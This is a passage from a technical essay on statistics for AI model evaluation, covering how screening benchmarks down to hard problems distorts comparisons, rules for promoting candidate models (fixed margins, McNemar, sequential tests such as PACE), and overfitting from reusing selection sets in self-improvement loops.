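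A rise in violations on the hard set does not show how often the new model will break the rules in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated this by taking a roughly representative sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, having Sol rewrite the last response in each, and grading the results automatically. This simulation predicted about as many violations overall as a matching simulation of GPT-5.5. The only statistically significant changes were a rise in sexual content from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of responses and a fall in poor responses about mental health from 0.03 to 0.02 percent.

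On the hard set, by contrast, Sol scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on sexual content, and its clearest decline was in gore, which is not among the significant changes in the simulation. Both results can be right. If conversations like those in the gore set came up once in 10,000 turns, a 9-point fall would add about one violation per 100,000 turns, while the predicted rise in sexual content would add about 20. The simulation is not conclusive, though, because OpenAI used a lenient significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories tested, and a rare category could change considerably without reaching significance.

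The card for GPT-5.5 also describes a factual accuracy test built from conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often, because it made more claims. If many of the flagged errors were GPT-5.4's, the test was biased against it, and both measured gains may be larger than the real ones.

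In the Astra card, OpenAI acknowledges a similar bias in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Its attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says those models' lower scores are expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had no part in Astra's training data. These prompts test whether Astra's defences extend to unfamiliar attacks, but the older models are still at a disadvantage. In a separate test, the attackers adjust to the replies of whichever model they face, as in the competitions Bowman and Dahl proposed, though the match is not exact. Astra improved on that test too, which is better evidence that it is more resistant to attacks than its predecessors.

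### Reducing the distortion

Filtering with a varied panel of models spreads the disadvantage across them. Phang and colleagues suggest combining different adversaries or weighting each example by how many adversaries' filters select it. They expect this to take much more compute and to reduce the penalty on any one model, but not the share of examples on which people disagree.

Models outside the panel still have an advantage. Suppose a pool has three equally large topics and three models, each with a solve rate of 90 percent on a different topic and 60 percent on the other two. All three score 70 percent on the pool. If two of them form the panel, and the screen keeps the problems that both fail on one attempt each, each panel member scores 65 percent on a fresh attempt at those problems and the third model scores 80 percent.

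A public leaderboard can leave the screening models out of the ranking, or at least mark their scores as not comparable. Phang and colleagues similarly advise against using the adversary, the model used to build a dataset, to measure how hard that dataset is. The same caution applies to closely related models, such as later versions trained from the same starting model.

A team deciding whether to replace its incumbent model has to include the incumbent in the comparison. It could use other models to select the hard problems, as long as they are no more closely related to the incumbent than to the candidates. It could also build one hard set from the incumbent's failures and another from the candidate's. This would expose the false lead in the algebra and geometry example, because A and B would each win by 27 points on the other's failures. But building both sets requires running both models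 on the whole pool, and the team could just compare those scores.

Capping the number of survivors per topic helps preserve coverage. With a cap of 50, A's hard set would have 50 algebra and 50 geometry problems, and A and B would both score 70 percent again. Keeping all 300 problems and giving each topic half of the total weight produces the same expected scores but lowers A's standard error from about 4.1 points to 2.6. Neither method can restore a topic with no survivors. Both also correct only for the topics a team has labeled, so the surviving algebra problems may still be the kinds that A finds hardest.

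The most direct remedy is to publish the full-pool score beside the hard-set score. To save money, a team can run the full pool only for candidates it is seriously considering. OpenAI's traffic simulations similarly supplement its Production Benchmarks, although they too are hard to compare across cards. In April, OpenAI estimated that 56 in 100,000 turns by GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy. Its July estimate for Sol was 8.6 in 100,000, but it had changed the simulation considerably in between.

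If running the full pool is impractical, a team can add back a random sample of the discarded problems. In the algebra and geometry example, it could keep A's 300 failures and a random tenth of the 700 problems A solved, and count each sampled problem ten times. This gives an unbiased estimate of a candidate's full-pool score from 370 problems instead of 1,000, but for a candidate like B the standard error rises from 1.3 points to about 4. That is precise enough to detect the loss of a candidate's algebra ability, but not a drop of two or three points.

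## Setting the score a candidate must reach to be promoted

After scoring a candidate on the hard set, a team must decide whether to replace the incumbent with it. The team could mistakenly promote a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, or reject one that is better. Raising the promotion threshold makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. Running more problems, or running each problem more times, can reduce both but costs money.

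Wrongly promoting a candidate and wrongly rejecting one rarely do equal harm. Promoting an equally good candidate wastes some effort, promoting a worse one harms users until somebody notices, and rejecting a better one forgoes the improvement.

### Running both systems anew

Suppose the incumbent is the baseline itself. In the example pool, an identical candidate should solve about 92 of the 405 problems that the baseline failed in a one-attempt screen. Compared with the baseline's recorded failures, that counts as 92 wins and no losses. The probability of a fair coin landing heads 92 times in a row is about 2 in 10^28, so the candidate would pass even a very strict statistical test despite being identical to the incumbent.

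Comparing the candidate with a new run of the baseline removes this regression to the mean. If both systems solve a problem with probability p, the chance that only the candidate succeeds is p(1 − p), and so is the chance that only the baseline does. Over the 405 problems, this adds up to about 42 wins and 42 losses for the candidate. On the other 320 or so, both systems succeed or both fail.

A stored score can also be too high. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies open contests in which the best entry so far becomes the base for the next one. In one contest, the organisers run each new entry once and compare it with the best entry's stored score. Part of that stored score is probably luck, so an equally good new entry will fall short more often than not. A team that keeps an old score for its incumbent therefore sets the required score too low just after a screen and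 too high after a promotion, and can correct both errors by running the incumbent again.

The same new runs of the incumbent can be compared with several candidates, so extra runs add fairly little compute per candidate. With one run of each system on the example set, the measured difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Using four runs of the incumbent and one of the candidate reduces this to 1.8.

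### Any gain, or a fixed margin

The simplest rule promotes a candidate if its measured score is higher than the incumbent's. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, describes this rule as near-universal among agents that edit themselves. On the example hard set, it would promote a candidate identical to the incumbent about 48 percent of the time. Zanolini and Le, working with a small language model, made an edit that only renamed a variable, and the edited version beat a new run of the original in 8 of 20 comparisons.

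A team can instead require the gain to exceed a fixed margin δ. If a system's score varies from run to run with standard deviation σ, and the team averages m runs of each system, the noise in the difference has standard deviation

e = σ√(2/m).

A useless candidate then passes with probability 1 − Φ(δ/e), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. In a contest that Zanolini and Le simulated, with three runs of each system, the margin δ was about equal to e, so a useless candidate would pass 16 percent of the time. Reducing this to 5 percent with the same margin would take nine runs of each system.

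The formula assumes that the candidate's scores vary as much as the incumbent's. If they vary twice as much, the 16 percent becomes 26 percent. Zanolini and Le found that the run-to-run standard deviation differed by a factor of ten between versions of their small model. A team that sets its margin by rerunning the incumbent should therefore rerun the candidate too.

The best-known fixed margin comes from AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself. It replaced the network that generated its training games only if a newer one won more than 55 percent of 400 games against it. An equally strong network would pass about 2 percent of the time, and one with a true win rate of 52 percent would pass about 10 percent of the time, so the program would usually reject slightly stronger networks. This probably did little harm, because training continued whether or not a network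 passed. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped the requirement and kept updating one network.

### The paired McNemar test

The McNemar test adapts the margin to the number of problems on which the two systems differ. Problems that both solve or both fail don't show which system is better, so the test ignores them. If the systems are equally good, each differing problem is as likely to be a win for the candidate as a loss. With W wins among N differing problems, the one-sided p-value is the chance of at least W heads in N coin tosses:

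p = [C(N, W) + C(N, W + 1) + … + C(N, N)] / 2^N.

On the example set, which has 85 differing problems, a candidate needs at least 51 wins and at most 34 losses to pass a test at the 5 percent level. That is a net gain of 17 problems, or 4.2 points. With 50 wins and 35 losses, the p-value would be about 6 percent and the candidate would fail.

Using the same problems for both systems reduces the standard error of the comparison from about 2.9 points to 2.3, because differences in difficulty between problems would add noise to an unpaired comparison.

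The next table gives each candidate's approximate chance of promotion under three rules, with one new run of each system on the 405 problems. The baseline solves some of these problems at a rate of 0.5 and others at a rate of 0.1. The two better candidates solve these groups at rates of 0.55 and 0.15, and 0.6 and 0.2. The worse candidate solves them at rates of 0.45 and 0.05.

| Rule | 3.5 points worse | Identical | 3.5 points better | 6.9 points better |
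|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any measured gain | 5% | 48% | 92% | over 99% |
| Gain of more than 2 points | under 1% | 18% | 72% | 98% |
| McNemar test at 5% | under 1% | 4% | 40% | 85% |

The any-gain rule seldom promotes the worse candidate here, so most of its mistaken promotions replace a system with an equally good one. With only 40 problems in the same mix, it would promote the worse candidate about a quarter of the time.

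The McNemar test rejects most useless candidates, but it also rejects the 3.5-point improvement more than half the time. When good proposals are rare, many of the candidates it promotes will therefore be useless. If one proposal in ten is a real 3.5-point improvement and the other nine change nothing, about 18 percent of promotions under the any-gain rule would be real improvements. Under the McNemar test, only a little over half would be, even though each useless proposal has less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

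Running each system four times would lower the standard error to about 1.1 points. A gain of 1.9 points would then be enough at the 5 percent level, and the 3.5-point improvement would pass about 90 percent of the time. The team would test the average difference per problem instead of using the McNemar test, which needs a single pass or fail from each system on each problem. The evaluation would take 3,240 runs instead of 810.

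Repeating runs reduces the effect of chance in the attempts, but not in the selection of tasks. To estimate the effect of task selection, Xia and colleagues drew new sets of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gain for each. They drew whole tasks rather than individual attempts because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results.

### Choosing on one half and confirming on the other

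The McNemar test's 5 percent level applies to a single candidate that the team chose before seeing its score. If a team runs the incumbent and four candidates identical to it once each, all five have the same chance of getting the highest score, so at least one candidate will beat the incumbent about 80 percent of the time. A team that tested only the best of the four at the 5 percent level would promote a candidate no better than the incumbent more than 5 percent of the time.

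To avoid this, a team can split the hard set, pick the best candidate on one half, and promote it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. Because the second half isn't used to pick the winner, its result is free of selection bias. But the rule accepts any gain on that half, and a candidate with no real improvement shows one about 47 percent of the time. With four identical candidates, the rule would promote one in slightly over a third of decisions.

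Applying the McNemar test to the second half brings the rate of false promotions back under 5 percent but raises the threshold. Two equal systems would get different results on about 42 of the roughly 202 problems in that half, and a candidate would need 27 wins to 15 losses on those to pass, a net gain of about 6 points. The split doesn't increase the number of runs, since candidates that lose on the first half never run on the second.

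The confirming half of a set works only once, because its results influence which system becomes the incumbent for the next round.

### A threshold based on past proposals

A 5 percent test uses the same standard for every proposal, but a team may know how its proposals usually turn out. Suppose their true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², and measurement adds independent normal noise with variance e². After observing a gain g, the best estimate of the true effect is

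μ + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (g − μ).

If the noise is large compared with the differences between proposals, the fraction is small and the estimate stays close to the average proposal. The estimate is positive only when g is greater than

τ* = −μe²/s².

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows that promoting a candidate if and only if it exceeds this threshold gives the largest expected improvement from a single decision. If the average proposal has no effect (μ = 0), the threshold is zero and the any-gain rule is best.

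On the example hard set, e is 2.3 points. If the average proposal lowers the score by 2 points and s is 3, the threshold is about 1.1 points. If s is 1 instead, the threshold rises above 10 points, because hardly any proposal would be good enough to explain a large measured gain. A 5 percent test uses a threshold of about 1.6e, or 3.7 points here, whatever the proposals are like. With s equal to 3, that would be the best threshold only if the average proposal lowered the score by 6.5 points.

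An average that bad is possible. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every candidate on 600 separate questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the instruction they replaced, and the average change in score ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points, depending on the model and task.

The right threshold can therefore change sharply during a run. On a task of sorting questions into 50 types, Hu and Tang's pilot for a 7-billion-parameter model gave μ = 4.9 and s = 4.8 for first rewrites, and μ = −7.2 and s = 7.2 for later ones. With independent noise and a variance of 0.1 per question, which is within the range they observed, a test on 16 questions would lead the formula to accept a first rewrite that scored up to 13 points worse than the original, but to require a later one to score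 almost 9 points better. On 256 questions, both thresholds would be less than a point from zero.

Hu and Tang also required the measured gain to be positive, after an automatic version of their rule promoted candidates with lower scores. That version estimated s from the loop's own results, and the estimate fell close to zero. Because the rule divides by s², such a small estimate can produce almost any threshold.

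Noise is also not independent when several candidates are compared with the same run of the incumbent, since an unlucky run makes them all look better. Hu and Tang give a fuller formula for this case. It splits each candidate's gain into the group's average gain and the candidate's lead over that average, and it discounts the average more when the incumbent's luck could explain more of it.

The main drawback is the size of the pilot. Scoring 55 to 152 candidates on 600 questions each takes 33,000 to about 91,000 runs per setting. A team that promotes a new system twice a year will have too few past proposals to estimate μ and s, so a McNemar test with enough runs is probably the better option for it.

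### Stopping early

All the rules so far are applied once, after every run has finished. A team might prefer to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but running an ordinary McNemar test after each problem isn't a safe way to do that, because each test gives a candidate with no real improvement another chance to pass by luck.

Sequential tests allow for these repeated looks. Volunteers who develop Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, use one to test patches by playing the patched engine against the current one. Their method, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two hypotheses after each result: that the patch is no better, and that it is better by a stated amount. Applied to a hard set, the second hypothesis might be that the candidate wins a share q of the differing problems. A running total starts at zero, and the team adds

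- ln(2q) for each win, and
- ln(2(1 − q)), a negative number, for each loss.

With both error rates at 5 percent, the team promotes the candidate when the total reaches ln(19), or 2.94, and rejects it when the total falls to −2.94. A candidate with the example's 6.9-point improvement wins about 64 percent of its differing problems. With q set to 0.64, the test would need about 65 differing problems on average, which means running roughly 270 to 310 of the hard set's 405 problems. Some comparisons would run out of problems before reaching either limit.

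Staged evaluation is a cruder way to save money. It tries a candidate on a few problems and drops it if it does badly. Hu and Tang report that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, evaluates new versions on progressively larger groups of tasks. On the example set, a team could start with 60 problems and drop any candidate that scores below the incumbent on them. This would remove about 44 percent of useless candidates and reduce the average number of problems run per useless candidate by almost 40 percent. It would also discard about one in nine of the 6.9-point improvements. Passing the small stage is weak evidence of improvement by itself, so the team still needs a threshold for the full set.

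### PACE

PACE is a sequential test for deciding whether an agent should keep a change to itself. Shawn explains it as a betting game.

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the candidate and the incumbent on the same problem. If both succeed or both fail, go to the next problem.
3. If the candidate wins, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ. If it loses, multiply the wealth by 1 − λ. Shawn sets λ, the share of the wealth bet each time, to 0.5, so the factors are 1.5 and 0.5.
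4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, promote the candidate. With α at 5 percent, this means a wealth of 20.
5. If the problems run out first, reject the candidate.

If a candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is at best fair, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks and whenever it stops.

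Eight wins in a row bring the wealth to 25.6 and promote the candidate. Nine wins and one loss give 19.2, just below the threshold. Each loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so the required lead grows with the number of losses. After 85 differing problems, the candidate would need 57 wins to 28 losses to be above the threshold, compared with 51 to 34 for a single McNemar test, but it could have crossed the threshold earlier.

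A sequential probability ratio test with q at 0.75 would use the same factors, 1.5 and 0.5, so PACE with this bet is best suited to candidates that win three-quarters of the differing problems. If a candidate wins less than about 63 percent, the wealth tends to shrink, and PACE wouldn't reliably detect the improvement even on a much larger set. On the example hard set, PACE would promote the 3.5-point improvement roughly 20 percent of the time and the 6.9-point one roughly 60 percent. Betting a quarter of the wealth instead of half would raise the 60 percent to about 75 percent, with the same protection against useless candidates.

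### PACE's reported results

Shawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In each round, another language model proposed an edit to the agent's standing instructions, and PACE accepted or rejected it based on the same 40 school mathematics problems. Shawn used a separate set of 120 problems to check whether each accepted edit had really helped.

In one experiment, Shawn planted a harmful instruction that an edit could remove. The any-gain rule accepted 3.0 to 3.4 edits per run, and 30 to 42 percent of them did not improve results on the separate problems. PACE accepted only the edit that removed the harmful instruction. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the any-gain rule gained 54, but the any-gain rule's results varied so much over five runs that Shawn does not claim a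 higher average for PACE.

These gains are far larger than most teams will see, and a paired test with a fixed number of problems did just as well. In this set-up, PACE can't promote a candidate unless it leads by at least eight problems out of 40, or 20 points. Shawn also varied the size of the set and α and found that PACE kept working, but a gain of 57 points would pass under almost any setting. When a milder handicap left only about 18 points to gain, PACE gained 14 and the any-gain rule gained 18.

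In a more realistic experiment, the agents answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available. The any-gain rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100 percent of them were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted at most 0.3 edits per run, which is one edit over a model's three runs. The reported false rate of 33 percent seems to be an average over those runs, which would mean that the one accepted edit was false. The fixed-size paired test accepted almost as few edits, at most 0.7 per run.

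The experiments are good evidence that the any-gain rule accepts many useless edits on a small, noisy set, but weaker evidence that this does much harm. The damage was clearest in the smallest model, and Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs but not in their later pre-registered ones. None of the stricter rules they tested over whole runs reliably ended ahead of the any-gain rule.

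### One decision or a whole run

Shawn states that PACE limits the chance of a false promotion for each candidate, not for a whole run. A loop that tests 100 useless candidates at the 5 percent level may promote up to five of them on average, and will very probably promote at least one.

*SGM* (2025) aims to control the error over a whole run. It is a statistical version of the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. SGM replaces the proof with statistical evidence and divides a fixed error budget among all the decisions. For example, a team could test candidate number t at a level of 0.05/(t(t + 1)). These levels never add up to more than 5 percent, however long the run lasts. The first candidate would be tested at 2.5 percent and the tenth at 0.045 percent. With PACE's bets, the tenth candidate would need 19 straight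 wins, instead of the eight needed at 5 percent.

Shawn decided against a correction across rounds because of this strictness. A version that controlled the false discovery rate over the run missed the planted improvement entirely when α was 1 percent. Shawn argues that testing each candidate separately is enough in practice, but presents this as an experimental observation, not a theorem.

Hu and Tang question even the guarantee for each decision, which assumes one fixed candidate and new problems. A loop that picks the best of several candidates before testing, or reuses problems across rounds, breaks those assumptions.

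### The noise tolerance in RRSI

Some systems combine a score threshold with other conditions. *CARE* (2026), a method for improving customer-service agents, promotes a new model if its offline score is at least equal to the deployed model's, an online comparison supports the change, and a person approves it. The offline condition is loose, because a candidate identical to the deployed model would meet it about half the time on the example hard set. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the online comparison and human approval.

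RRSI, Xia and colleagues' method for improving agent harnesses, sets its noise tolerance δ by running the unchanged starting harness repeatedly and measuring how much its scores vary. The tolerance was 3 passes out of 178 attempts, or 1.7 points, on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It was 60 out of roughly 14,100 graded criteria on the legal benchmark, and 5 passes out of 244 attempts on engineering design tasks.

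However, RRSI doesn't require a candidate to beat the incumbent by the tolerance δ. It rejects any candidate that scores more than δ below the best score so far, which stops small losses from adding up. The cost rule it then applies depends on whether the candidate's gain over the incumbent is greater than δ.

If the gain is greater, the candidate may use more tokens, up to a limit that rises with the gain. On Terminal-Bench, the limit is a 10 percent increase plus 25 percent for each additional pass. One early edit gained 7 passes, which allowed an increase of 185 percent. It used 130 percent more tokens, and RRSI accepted it.

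If the gain is no greater than δ, RRSI calculates

w_s × (change in score) − w_c × (relative change in cost) + w_n × (number of new component types),

and accepts the candidate only if the result is positive. The weights w_s, w_c and w_n are fixed before the run. For coding tasks w_s is zero, so a small gain earns no credit, and a candidate has to be cheaper or add a type of component that no accepted edit has used before. An edit that gained 3 passes and cost 26 percent more failed this test. Another edit reduced the cost by 14 percent but lost 5 passes, which put it below the floor.

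This is reasonable for controlling costs, but it lets RRSI promote a candidate with no measured gain, or even a small measured loss. It also doesn't hold the chance that a useless candidate clears δ at a set level. For the engineering tasks, Xia and colleagues took δ from the most extreme 1 percent of differences between random halves of the starting harness's attempts. For the coding and legal tasks, δ is only the observed spread between reruns. The best score so far is probably inflated because it is the highest of several noisy scores, so the floor is somewhat stricter than it looks.

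On the legal benchmark, RRSI accepted four edits from 32 candidates over 20 rounds. The resulting harness averaged 43.6 on three other workplace benchmarks, compared with 39.7 for the starting harness, and a second full search reached 43.7. When Xia and colleagues removed the acceptance rules, the score on the selection tasks rose from 90.5 to 91.5, but the average on the other benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 41.0. They removed the rules together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the noise tolerance.

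## What happens when one set selects many candidates

Teams usually score more than one candidate. A team may try 20 prompts on the hard set and keep the best, or run a loop that scores hundreds of proposals on the same problems over several weeks.

Picking the best of 20 prompts by their scores on one set leads to the winner's curse. The top scorer is probably lucky as well as good, so its score is probably too high, even if the team wrote all 20 prompts before scoring any of them. A loop that uses earlier scores to decide which candidates to try next adds a second error, adaptive overfitting. Over many rounds, the candidates can end up fitting the problems in the set better than other problems of the same kind.

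### The best of 20 equal candidates

Suppose a team screens the example pool with eight attempts, which leaves 187 problems, and then tests 20 candidates whose solve rates all equal the baseline's. Each has a true score of 4.8 percent, or about 9 problems. Luck gives a single run a standard deviation of 2.8 problems, or 1.5 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 2.8 points too high. (An exact count gives about 3.0, because scores this close to zero have more room to rise than to fall.)

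| | Full pool | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,000 | 187 |
| True score of every candidate | 59.5% | 4.8% |
| Standard deviation of one run | 0.96 points | 1.5 points |
| Expected score of the best of 20 | 61.3% | 7.6% |
| Error as a share of the true score | 3% | 58% |

Pruning reduces the standard deviation of a run's score from 9.6 problems to 2.8, but it reduces the expected number of correct answers by a much larger factor, from 595 to 9. When solve rates are low, the standard deviation is close to the square root of that expected number, so the relative error depends on how many problems the candidates solve and hardly at all on how many the set contains.

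Pruning can slightly improve the choice of model while making the winner's score much more misleading. Suppose one of the 20 candidates solves the harder problems 15 percent of the time and the others solve them 10 percent of the time. The better candidate would come first a little over a third of the time on the hard set, compared with about a quarter on the full pool, where luck on the easier problems obscures its advantage.

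Real differences between candidates reduce the overstatement. If true scores have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation e, a formula in Hu and Tang gives the expected overstatement for the best of K candidates as

κ_K × e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ_K is the expected highest of K standard normal draws (1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.87 for 20). If s and e were both 1.5 points, the best of 20 would appear to beat the average candidate by about 4 points, and half of that lead would be real.

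The only luck in this example is in the attempts, so running the winner again on the same 187 problems would correct its score. If a candidate happened to suit these 187 problems better than similar ones, only testing it on new problems would reveal that.

### When earlier scores shape later candidates

Suppose a test's n problems are a random sample from a much larger collection, and a model's true score is its average over that collection. For one model, the chance that the measured score misses the true one by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). For k models fixed in advance, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5 percent gives

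t = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

The error is of order √(log k / n) for k models and n problems, so it grows slowly as models are added. With 187 problems, the bound is 13 points for 20 models and 17 for 1,000. Actual errors on a hard set would be smaller, because scores near zero vary less than the bound assumes.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that this kind of correction fails once the choice of model depends on earlier results from the same data. For example, if we fill in 200 answer sheets for 200 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, the best sheet should score about 60 percent. If we then reverse all the answers on every sheet that scored below half and take the majority answer to each question across the 200 sheets, the combined sheet should score about 79 percent, although it would get only 50 percent on new questions.

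With 800 sheets, the best single sheet would score 61 percent and the combined sheet about 94 percent. The error in the combined sheet's score grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of sheets and n is the number of problems, until the score nears the ceiling. This is the worst-case order of error for adaptive choices.

The same rate follows from counting possible histories. If a loop learns one yes-or-no answer per round, k rounds have 2^k possible histories, each of which could lead to a different final model. Replacing k with 2^k in the formula turns log k into k log 2. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of count to show that a method can limit overfitting by revealing little. A loop that runs for 100 rounds and promotes at most four candidates has about 4.1 million possible histories, roughly as many as 22 yes-or-no answers would produce. For 187 problems, this lowers the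 bound on the final error from about 44 points to about 22. The count assumes that the loop learns only whether each candidate won on the problems.

### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Thresholdout, an algorithm from the same paper, lets developers check many models against a held-out set without seeing most of the scores. It compares a model's average scores on the training and held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer receives a score with random noise added. Otherwise, the developer receives only confirmation that the two are close. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

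Blum and Hardt (2015) designed the Ladder for public competitions.

1. The organisers score a new entry privately.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, they publish its score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, they return the old best score.

The coin-tossing strategy fails against this rule because almost every answer sheet gets the same response. With the right step size, the error in the best published score is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For 187 problems, n^(−1/3) alone is 17 points, so the guarantee is of little use for a small hard set, though withholding the scores of losing entries may still help in practice.

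Both methods also assume that only scores leak. In many automated loops, the model that proposes changes reads failed attempts at the selection problems, which reveal far more than a score does.

### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up

Reusing test sets for years has done much less damage than it could have in the worst case. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises the evidence. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet and 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10, but the models' rankings barely changed. Improvements on the old images carried over to the new ones, whereas the newest models should have lost the most if developers had been fitting their models to the old images. The drop is more likely to have come from slight differences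 in the new images.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a platform where entrants see their score on one part of the test data but win based on their score on a hidden part. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One explanation is that models trained for the same benchmark often give the same answers, as Mania and colleagues (2019) found, so a thousand of them amount to far fewer independent tries. Another is that the worst-case error shrinks as the number of classes grows, which Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved. A random guess among 1,000 classes is almost always wrong, so its score gives very little information about the right answers.

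To test the effect, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on two image datasets and three language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training). They then picked the combination that did best on the test set and the one that did best on separate validation data, and compared the two on the test set.

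The gap averaged 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. Both methods picked the same combination in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs. When every model was tuned on the test set, no ranking changed by more than two adjacent models swapping places.

The combination chosen on the test set has the highest test score by definition, so the gap can never be negative. Fregonara and colleagues stress that the gap is statistically significant for every model, but this was close to inevitable. The size of the gap is more informative. Relative to run-to-run variation, it was largest on the language tasks, which had the smaller test sets.

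The stable rankings also depend on tuning every model the same way. On MRPC, the two best models were 0.3 points apart when both were tuned without using the test set. Tuning only the second-best model on the test set would have put it 0.9 points ahead.

The experiment uses random search, which picks combinations without looking at earlier results, so it measures only the winner's curse among 30 candidates. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier scores could overfit more.

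### Small hard sets lack most of this protection

Similarity between candidate models does less to limit lucky scores on a hard set than on a full benchmark. On the example pool, two runs of the unchanged baseline would each solve about 595 problems, with about 503 in common. On the 187-problem hard set, each run would solve about 9 problems, with only one in common. Pruning has removed most of the problems that both runs would solve, so even closely related candidates get nearly independent chances at a lucky score.

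The argument from many classes still applies to a coding task or a mathematics problem, where nobody could work out the answer from a list of scores. But it does not rule out overfitting when the proposing model sees the problem, the failed attempt and sometimes the correct answer, because the model can then write advice for that one problem into the prompt.

ImageNet's validation set, with 50,000 images, is also about 267 times as large as the example hard set. Both theoretical rates fall with the square root of n, so the same search could produce an error about 16 times as large on the hard set. An automated loop can also try hundreds of candidates in a day, choosing each one in response to the last result.

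### Hu and Tang's self-rewriting loops

Hu and Tang ran loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The selection sets were small, but they contained ordinary questions rather than only those a baseline had failed. In each of 20 generations, the model saw four questions it had answered wrongly and wrote four new versions of its instruction. The loop kept the best new version if it beat the current instruction on the selection set. Hu and Tang measured the real gain on 600 held-out questions.

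The hypotheses for the main study were written down before the first run. The failures shown to the model came from a separate pool of 256 questions, so changing the size of the selection set changed only the scoring. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table gives averages over eight runs in which the loop accepted any measured gain.

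| Model and task | Inflation with 16 questions | With 64 | With 256 | Held-out gain with 16 questions | With 64 | With 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

With 16 selection questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, a difference of only two or three questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high. This drop in inflation was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

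Rerunning the final instruction on the same questions would not have removed this inflation. The models used greedy decoding and the loop stored each answer, so the inflation came mostly from which questions happened to be in the selection set.

Inflation and real progress can occur together. On TREC, the loops improved greatly even with 16 questions, and more with 256. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points with 16 questions while held-out accuracy fell slightly. Someone who saw only the selection scores could not have told these two cases apart.

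### A lucky incumbent is harder to replace

Hu and Tang could compare the winner's curse in a single choice with what happened when they reused the selection set. In the first generation, no earlier choice had used this set. With 16 questions, their model of the winner's curse predicted that an accepted rewrite's measured gain would exceed its real gain by 9.0 points on average, and the observed excess was 9.1. The errors were larger in some individual settings. On Banking77, the model predicted an excess of 7.0 points, but the observed excess was 12.9.

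Later rewrites had to beat an incumbent that had won on the same 16 questions. Their measured gains were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for a fresh set. Hu and Tang suggest that the incumbent's luck acts as an extra threshold, an effect they call lock-in.

Lock-in would slow the growth of inflation but not stop it. With 16 questions, inflation averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 in the last ten, after adjusting for how easy each selection set was for the starting instruction.

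Reusing the same selection questions may also have a benefit. In a small exploratory test on TREC, Hu and Tang drew 64 new questions for every generation. Over three runs, the loop accepted 33 rewrites, 39 percent of them harmful, compared with 16 rewrites, 25 percent of them harmful, when it reused the same questions. The held-out gain was also smaller with new questions, at 14.4 points instead of 21.3. When most proposals are harmful, as they were here, new questions give each bad proposal another chance to score well. However, three runs are too few to settle the matter, and the loops with new questions also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

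### Stricter rules over whole runs

With 16 selection questions, loops that used a threshold calibrated on past proposals ended with held-out scores 2.1 points lower on average than loops that accepted any gain. Loops that chose on half the questions and confirmed on the other half averaged 1.6 points lower than loops that accepted any gain. Neither difference was statistically significant over 32 pairs of runs. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3.2-point improvement from the calibrated threshold, so it could have missed a smaller one.

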